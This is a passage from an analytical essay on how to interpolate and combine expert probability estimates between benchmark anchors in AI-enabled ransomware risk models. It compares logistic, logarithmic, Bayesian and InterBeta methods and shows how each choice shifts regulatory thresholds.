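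Risk factors that are quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, have no natural ceiling and need a different rule. One option is to draw a straight line between the logarithms of the two anchor values. Halfway between 10 groups and 30, this gives √(10 × 30), or about 17, instead of 20. With this rule, interpolating each factor and then multiplying gives the same result as interpolating the product directly. If five factors each double between two anchors, both methods give 5.7 times the product's value at the lower anchor when the score is halfway between them. With ordinary straight lines, interpolating each factor gives 7.6 times that value, and interpolating the product gives 16.5 times. The logarithmic result therefore doesn't depend on how finely the analyst has split the risk, though this doesn't prove that the lower figure is right.

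### The curve in the pilot

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to the pilot's answers using what they call a Bayesian interpolation approach. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that randomly sample many values of a curve's parameters, favouring those that fit the data and the analyst's prior assumptions. They chose a Bayesian method to limit overfitting with so few data points and to give less weight to estimates on which the experts disagreed. They describe the curve as illustrating the general trend rather than providing precise probabilities.

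Their paper doesn't give the formula for the curve or the prior assumptions. It also doesn't specify whether the curve has to rise or whether it must start at the 25% baseline. Readers can see the plotted curve and the experts' individual answers, but they can't reproduce the interpolation or extend it to a new model. The pilot's figure of 30–35% for the models of the time depends partly on these missing details. For the best of those models, which scored 32 minutes, straight-line interpolation would give 33% on a scale of minutes and 35% on a log scale, so the published range is at least plausible.

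Agreement about weak AI shouldn't decide the shape of the curve for strong models, but it can if anchors with more disagreement get less weight. The experts nearly agreed at the easiest anchor and disagreed most at the hardest. If an analyst weights each average by the inverse of its squared standard error on the log-odds scale, the easiest anchor gets about 90% of the total weight. A logistic curve in log minutes then gives only 45% at 330 minutes, where the experts' average was 58.2%. Murray and colleagues may have weighted the averages differently, which is one reason it would help to know their formula.

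In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues show an illustrative curve but don't recommend a formula. They treat the experts' answers as a table of separate levels that analysts can later interpolate and extrapolate.

### A method from dose-finding

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before AI benchmarks. A doctor planning a drug trial may be able to estimate how often patients will react badly to a low dose and to a high one, but not the α and β of a logistic curve.

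*A New Perspective on Priors for Generalized Linear Models* (Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson, 1996) proposes asking experts about success probabilities at chosen settings and deriving beliefs about the parameters from their answers. A curve with two parameters needs two settings. The expert gives a distribution for the probability at each setting, and the two distributions together imply a distribution over whole curves.

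Whitehead and Williamson (1998) apply the idea to drug doses in *Bayesian Decision Procedures Based on Logistic Regression Models for Dose-Finding Studies*. They express prior opinion as results from imaginary patients at two doses. If a doctor expects 20% of patients to react badly to a dose and gives that opinion the weight of ten patients, the calculation includes two bad reactions among ten imaginary patients. They refit the curve as real patients' results arrive. They use the logarithm of the dose, so their curve resembles the pilot's fit in log minutes.

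This method would make the pilot's curve easy to revise. Suppose an analyst draws a logistic curve, in minutes, through the averages at 7 and 330 minutes, and gives the 58.2% average at 330 minutes the same weight as ten attempts. A realistic trial with a model of that ability then yields 8 successes in 20 attempts. The combined estimate at 330 minutes is (5.82 + 8)/30, or about 46%. The estimate at 180 minutes also falls, from 43% to 37%, although the trial tested no model at that level.

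It is hard to decide how many attempts an expert's opinion should count for. If the experts' answers count for 1,000 attempts, a trial of 20 will hardly change them. The curve also applies the trial's result at one level to all the others, which helps only if its shape is roughly right. Drug researchers soon get real results to correct a bad prior, but few experiments yet measure how often attackers succeed with a given AI.

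### Filling a table from a few cases

Users of Bayesian networks have a related problem. When a variable depends on several others, experts need to give a probability distribution for every combination of those other variables' values. Researchers have developed several ways to calculate most of these distributions from a few of the experts' answers.

In the ranked nodes method, the experts or the analyst choose a formula that combines the influencing variables, the weight of each variable, and a measure of spread. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method assigns each ordered state an interval on a scale from 0 to 1 and spreads probability around the combined value. The intervals are usually equally wide, which amounts to choosing rank as the axis.

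With the weighted sum algorithm from *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, experts estimate probabilities only for combinations that naturally go together. For example, an expert might consider a model that can solve a hard Cybench task and whatever BountyBench tasks such a model could normally solve. The algorithm then estimates probabilities for the other combinations by taking weighted averages of the experts' answers. If the answer matching a model's Cybench result is 50%, the one matching its BountyBench result is 30%, and the benchmarks have equal weight, the estimate is 40%.

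Functional interpolation, developed by Podofillini and colleagues, asks about every combination of the best and worst states, and interpolates the parameters of the distributions in between. InterBeta, by Mascaro and Woodberry, needs only the overall best case and worst case. It represents each as a beta distribution, a flexible family with two parameters, A and B, and a mean of A/(A + B). For an intermediate case with weight w, it uses

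A = w × A(best) + (1 − w) × A(worst)

and the same formula for B.

These methods could help when a risk factor depends on more than one benchmark, a problem SaferAI has so far avoided by tying each factor to a single benchmark. The table shows what experts would have to judge for one factor that depends on two benchmarks with five anchors each.

| Method | Combinations to judge | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
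| Full table | 25 | None |
| Weighted sum algorithm | 10 at most | Which results go together, and the weight of each benchmark |
| Functional interpolation | 4 | The type of distribution |
| InterBeta with weights | 2 | The weight of each benchmark |
| Ranked nodes | 0 | The formula, the weights and the spread |

InterBeta would also be easy to combine with SaferAI's models, which already represent each expert's estimate of a probability as a beta distribution. But the means it produces don't generally follow a straight line. The sum A + B measures how concentrated a distribution is, and the interpolated mean stays closer to the mean of the more concentrated end. Suppose an expert's distribution has a mean of 27.0% and A + B = 100 at the easiest anchor, and a mean of 58.2% and A + B = 10 at the hardest. Halfway between, A is (27 + 5.82)/2 = 16.41 and B is (73 + 4.18)/2 = 38.59. The mean is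 therefore 29.8%, whereas a straight line gives 42.6%. Experts who are confident about weak AI and uncertain about strong AI would get a curve that stays low for most of its length. Interpolating the mean and variance instead of A and B avoids this.

### How accurate are these methods?

Researchers have tested these methods by collecting a full table from experts, hiding most of it, and comparing the calculated values with the hidden ones. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021) tested InterBeta this way in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, using two tables that experts had completed under the IDEA protocol, one about bees and other pollinators and one about households' access to food.

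InterBeta reproduced the general pattern in both, but when given only the best and worst cases, it smoothed away much of the variation between them. In one intermediate case in the food study, the experts' average for the share of households with high food security was 42%, and InterBeta gave 66%. In another, the figures were 87% and 46%. The basic version treats all the influences as equally important, but the experts thought income mattered far more than the others. Giving each influence its own weight improved the match considerably. Barons and colleagues also found little difference between averaging the experts' answers before interpolating and averaging them afterwards. They also tried interpolating the mean and variance instead of A and B, and neither approach was clearly better.

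*Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) compares InterBeta with ranked nodes and functional interpolation. On the largest table, about sea ice and polar bears, the basic version of InterBeta was more accurate than both and needed fewer answers. Adding a weight for each influence reduced its error by nearly 30% and would still have required 96% fewer numbers from experts than the full table. However, a computer chose the weights that best reproduced the complete answers, so experts asked for weights directly would probably do worse.

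An earlier comparison, *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016), evaluated five methods on two simple examples about human error and favoured a different one, functional interpolation. It coped best with influences that interact and with uncertainty that varies across the table, but the number of questions it needs grows exponentially with the number of influences. The two results are compatible, because a method with few questions works well if the influences add up and badly if one matters only in the presence of another. If a criminal needs both the skills that Cybench tests and those that BountyBench tests, adding up the two scores would overestimate the help from a model that is strong on only one.

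Such methods shouldn't be judged by their rankings alone. Perkusich and colleagues applied the weighted sum algorithm and ranked nodes to two kinds of decision at a software organisation. Both methods gave high ranks to the options that staff had chosen, but their probabilities were quite different. For a typical option, about 30% of the probability would have had to move between outcomes to make the two distributions match, and in one case 89%. This might not matter to someone who only needs a ranking, but a risk model multiplies the probabilities, so two curves that rank AI models identically can still produce very different estimates of damage.

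All these tests measure agreement with experts' fuller answers rather than with the real world, but an interpolation rule can at best reproduce those answers. SaferAI could run the same kind of test on its own data. Its simulated experts answered at ten anchors per benchmark, including the five that the human panel used. An analyst could fit each rule to the simulated answers at those five and see which best predicts the other five. Simulated answers are noisy, so the test would need several runs, and human experts might favour a different curve. It would still be a better basis for choosing a rule than how well a curve fits the five points used to draw it.

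## How is uncertainty carried between anchors and through the risk model?

An average estimate of 41% for a model between two anchors could come from five experts who all expect about 41%, or from three who expect 50% and two who expect 28%. A curve drawn through the averages looks the same in both cases. To preserve the information about how much experts differ, analysts have to carry each expert's range and the disagreement between experts through to the estimate of total damage.

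### Turning an answer into a distribution

Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to the four numbers (best guess, lowest, highest and confidence) that an expert gives for a risk factor at an anchor. They use a beta distribution for probabilities and a PERT distribution for quantities, such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution rescaled from the range 0 to 1 to a different minimum and maximum.

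Suppose an expert's best guess is 40%, and they are 80% confident that the true value is between 30% and 50%. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two sides, a beta distribution with A = 15.6 and B = 22.8 fits well. It peaks at 40%, has about a tenth of its probability below 30% and another tenth above 50%, and has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the expert were only 50% confident in the same range, the standard deviation would be about 15 points. A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't match the best guess and both ends of the range exactly. With a PERT distribution, the peak is set at the best guess, and the fitting procedure adjusts the minimum and maximum until the expert's range contains the stated share of the probability.

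The best guess is the most likely value, which differs from the average when the distribution is lopsided. Multiplying best guesses can therefore badly underestimate expected damage. If four independent quantities each have a mean 1.5 times their most likely value, the mean of their product is 1.5⁴, or about 5, times the product of the most likely values.

These distributions describe uncertainty about long-run averages, not how much damage varies from year to year. An attack that does $10 billion of damage once a decade has expected damage of $1 billion a year, but does none in about nine years out of ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to allow for such rare, extreme losses when they estimate an average, and suggest modelling these losses separately.

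### Drawing from one expert at a time

To get from these distributions to total damage, SaferAI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values:

1. The analyst sets the capability state for each benchmark.
2. The computer picks one expert, with an equal chance for each.
3. It draws a value for every risk factor from that expert's distributions.
4. It calculates the annual damage from those values, then returns to step 2.

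The results form a mixture in which each of nine experts supplies about a ninth of the draws. Each draw takes all its answers from one expert, which preserves any relationship between that expert's answers. Suppose one expert expects 10 criminal groups making 100 attempts each, and another expects 40 groups making 400 each. Their totals are 1,000 and 16,000 attempts, which average 8,500. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, half of the draws would combine one expert's number of groups with the other's attempts per group. Those draws would give 4,000 attempts, a total neither expert expects, and the overall average would fall to 6,250.

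For a single risk factor, the mixture's spread has two sources:

total variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

The pilot's final answers at the hardest anchor were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. The experts gave no ranges, but suppose each had a standard deviation of 8 points. The mixture's standard deviation would then be 18.4 points, and disagreement between experts would account for about four-fifths of the variance. If the computer instead drew one value from each expert every time and averaged the five values, the standard deviation would be only 3.6 points. About 90% of the results would lie between 52% and 64%, a range that contains none of the five answers.

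Once the simulation picks an expert, however, it draws that expert's risk factors independently, so it leaves out any general tendency the expert has to overrate or underrate AI.

### Combining the experts before or after drawing curves

For a model that scores between two anchors, an analyst can either draw a curve for each expert and average the curves, or average the experts' answers and draw one curve. The two methods give the same average with straight lines but not with logistic curves.

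The table uses logistic curves fitted to the pilot's two discussion groups, on a scale of minutes and by the same least-squares method as before. The average weights the groups by their number of experts (3 and 2).

| FST (minutes) | Group A's curve | Group B's curve | Average of the two curves | One curve fitted to the overall averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 52% | 32% | 44% | 43% |
| 330 | 70% | 37% | 57% | 57% |
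| 1,000 | 99% | 64% | 85% | 94% |

The order hardly affects the estimate within the range of the anchors. At 1,000 minutes, which is three times the FST of the top anchor, it changes the estimate by 9 points.

Neither combined column describes what anyone in the pilot believed. The single fitted curve falls between the two groups' views. For each extra hour of solving time, the odds of success rise by 25% on that curve, compared with 36% on group A's curve and 10% on group B's.

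The average of the two curves is not logistic either. A logistic curve's log-odds rise in a straight line, but the average's log-odds rise by 1.22 over the first 330 minutes, 0.87 over the next 330 and 0.57 over the 330 after that. Group A's curve has almost reached its ceiling by then, so most of the remaining rise comes from group B.

Averaging the groups' log-odds instead of their probabilities (logarithmic pooling) does produce a logistic curve, because an average of straight lines is a straight line. It gives 94% at 1,000 minutes, since group A's near-certainty has a large effect on the log-odds. But expected damage depends on the ordinary average of the probabilities, which SaferAI's one-expert-at-a-time simulation also calculates. This is a good reason to draw each group's curve before combining them.

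The analyst also has to interpolate each expert's uncertainty between anchors. Suppose an expert's distribution has a standard deviation of 8 points at two neighbouring anchors. If the analyst draws a value independently at each anchor and joins the two with a straight line, the standard deviation halfway along is 8/√2, or about 5.7 points. The expert then appears more certain between the anchors, where no estimate was elicited, than at the anchors themselves. The analyst can avoid this by drawing the same percentile at both anchors, so that a curve that starts high in the expert's range stays high and the standard deviation halfway is still about 8 points. This choice didn't arise in SaferAI's nine-scenario study because it reports results only for anchor states.

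### Why use a logarithmic scale for quantities?

SaferAI's ranges for quantities are more symmetric around the central estimate when measured as ratios than as differences. In the baseline for ransomware attacks on smaller firms, Murray and colleagues put the number of attempts per group at 200 a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The top of the range is 2.5 times the central estimate, and the central estimate is 2.7 times the bottom, while the differences are 300 and 125.

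Interpolating the logarithms fits this pattern. With 20 criminal groups at one anchor and 80 at the next, it gives 40 halfway, so the number doubles in each half of the gap. A straight line gives 50, so the number rises 2.5-fold in the first half and 1.6-fold in the second. The analyst can also interpolate the logarithms of the low and high ends of the expert's range.

It would be a mistake to also average different experts' answers on this logarithmic scale. If one expert expects 20 groups and another 200, averaging the logarithms gives 63, but expected damage depends on the ordinary average, which is 110. Logarithms also fail when a quantity starts at zero, as the number of attackers does when nobody yet attempts the attack. Experts then have to estimate an absolute number instead of a multiple of the baseline.

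### How small errors multiply

If a risk model multiplies ten factors and each estimate is 10% too low, the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its true value. If each is 10% too high, the product is about 2.6 times its true value. Errors compound slightly less in the ransomware model, because it adds the cost of recovery to the ransom instead of multiplying them. With ten estimates that were all 10% too low, it would predict a little over 40% of the true damage.

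How much these errors matter depends on whether they go in the same direction. Murray and colleagues give 90% ranges for nine uncertain steps in the baseline of the ransomware attack, including 25% to 90% for breaking in and 20% to 90% for getting malicious code to run. Multiplying the central estimates gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If the errors in the nine steps are independent, the top of the 90% range for the whole attack is roughly 12 times the bottom. If the errors all go in the same direction, the range is much wider, because multiplying the nine low ends gives 0.1% and multiplying the nine high ends gives 43%, nearly 400 times as much.

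Errors in risk factors that share anchors can be correlated for several reasons. Assigning a model to the wrong state shifts all five ransomware factors tied to that benchmark. An interpolation rule that gives values that are too low between two anchors also shifts all five, and if each is 10% too low, their product is 59% of its true value. An expert's view of how well benchmark tasks represent real attacks also influences all of that expert's answers, and the pilot's two groups disagreed on this point.

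Some errors would affect every scenario, such as testers failing to bring out a model's full ability. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would influence the results more than any other parameter if risk models included it explicitly.

SaferAI's simulation captures part of the dependence because it sets one benchmark state for all the factors that share it and draws from one expert at a time. It can't capture a mistake that all the experts make.

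### Uncertainty grows with capability

As the benchmark tasks got harder, the human panel disagreed more about quantities but not about probabilities. The disagreement about quantities directly affects the estimate of total damage, because the model multiplies by the number of groups and the number of attempts.

To see how this affected extreme outcomes, Murray and colleagues compared the distributions of total damage after removing differences in scale, by subtracting each distribution's median and dividing by the distance between its quartiles. The human panel's distribution had a heavier tail with the AI of late 2025 than in the baseline, and the heaviest tail with AI at the top anchors. This is reasonable, since nobody had seen an AI with those capabilities. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, and were least uncertain about the AI of late 2025. The range of possible damage widened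 as capability rose in almost all of the nine scenarios, mostly because the amounts of damage were larger rather than because extreme outcomes had more weight.

With a heavy tail, a few answers can determine the mean. If eight of nine experts' answers implied $100 million of damage a year and the ninth's implied $10 billion, the mean would be $1.2 billion, 12 times what most of them expected. The human panel's results were somewhat similar, with a mean above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

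This may help explain the gap between the two panels' estimates of the increase in total damage, which was sometimes more than tenfold. The comparison uses means, so one or two human experts could account for much of the gap. For the AI of late 2025, the panels' different anchors also affect the gap. Publishing the medians would help show how far the typical human expert was from the simulated experts.

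Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total damage would change if one of the four main factors, such as the number of attackers, were known exactly. All four contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree, so knowing any one of them exactly would leave most of it in place.

### Reading the curve backwards

Someone setting a risk threshold starts from a probability or an amount of damage and looks for the benchmark score at which a model would reach it. Suppose a regulator wants extra safeguards once the chance of success at the malware step reaches 40%. The pilot's averages give these thresholds:

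| Rule | FST at which the estimate reaches 40% |
|---|---|
| Step function | 244 minutes |
| Monotone cubic, scale in minutes | About 180 minutes |
| Straight lines, scale in minutes | 166 minutes |
| Logistic curve, scale in minutes | 143 minutes |
| Logistic curve, scale in log minutes | 72 minutes |

These rules give estimates that differ by only about 8 percentage points for a model that can solve tasks of up to 123 minutes, but the highest threshold is more than three times the lowest. That model would need the safeguards under the logarithmic curve, although the experts' own average for it was 35.4%.

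A small error in probability becomes a large error in the score wherever the curve is shallow:

error in the score ≈ error in the probability / slope of the curve

The threshold could be anywhere along a flat stretch of the curve. After the analyst pools the pilot's dip, the curve is flat at 35.7% from 42 to 123 minutes. With straight-line interpolation, a limit of 35.6% puts the threshold just below 42 minutes and a limit of 35.8% puts it at 124, yet nobody could defend choosing one of those limits over the other.

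A flat stretch can also affect thresholds some distance above it. Straight-line interpolation would reach 40% at 38 minutes if the experts' averages had all been 5 points higher, and at 214 minutes if they had all been 5 points lower. A shift of that size is quite possible with five experts.

The two groups' separate curves give thresholds even further apart. On a scale of minutes, group A's logistic curve reaches 40% at 89 minutes and group B's at 397, beyond the hardest task that either group considered. On a log scale, group B's curve is still below 40% at Cybench's hardest task. Straight lines joining group A's averages cross 40% three times, rising at 38 minutes, falling at 93 and rising again at 129.

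A regulator could avoid curves by counting how many experts gave a probability of at least 40% at each anchor. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, none of the five did so at 7 minutes, two did at 42 and 123 minutes, and three did at 244 and 330 minutes. The panel was split, and the answer depends more on which experts the regulator trusts than on the exact score.

Murray and colleagues' methodology gives an example of a threshold for total damage: being 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year once a model passes a certain score. A regulator could instead act when the mean estimate passes $1 billion, which may happen at a much lower score. When the mean lies above the 75th percentile, as it did for the human panel, the simulated chance that expected damage reaches the mean is below 25%. Analysts also have to decide how much of any overall limit on cyber damage to allow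 for a single scenario.

### Reporting a range instead of one probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much of an expert's uncertainty comes from ignorance. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so your "Belief" is 1/6. You can rule out a star only on the two blank sides, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

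An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe could be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Or the expert could be 0.1% certain that it will happen, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the rest. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

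The extra questions would be useful at the upper anchors, where experts are judging capabilities that no model has yet shown. Group B may have given low estimates because its members had good evidence against a large effect, or only because they doubted the evidence for one. Someone planning an uplift study would want to know which, because new results should more easily change the minds of experts who only had doubts.

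The argument is weaker for cyber risk than for human extinction, which Lohn mainly has in mind. He accepts that ordinary probability methods often suit cyberattacks, because there are enough of them to collect statistics and the steps are fairly well understood. The ransomware panel's ranges also reflected some of the experts' ignorance. An expert who gives a range of 20% to 80% is reporting more uncertainty than one who gives 45% to 55%, even if both have a best guess of 50%.

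Combining experts' judgments is also harder with Belief and Plausibility. Lohn considers two experts, one 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20%. If neither knows how to assign the remaining probability, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. These rules assume that each expert has independent evidence, but SaferAI's experts all read the same task descriptions. For experts who judge the same evidence, Lohn suggests a version of logarithmic pooling. He concedes that no rule suits every case and that some produce paradoxical results.

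Ranges are also awkward to calculate with. In the ransomware baseline, multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gave a chance of success between 0.1% and 43%, which is too wide to guide most decisions. It makes more sense to keep full distributions inside the risk model and report ranges at the end, along with each expert's separate result.

With a range, the regulator must decide which end should trigger action. In the pilot, requiring safeguards once any expert's estimate reached 40% would set the threshold at the 42-minute anchor. If every expert's estimate had to reach 40%, no anchor would trigger safeguards. The average at the hardest anchor was 58.2%, which obscures this choice because it doesn't show that two of the five experts were still below 40%.
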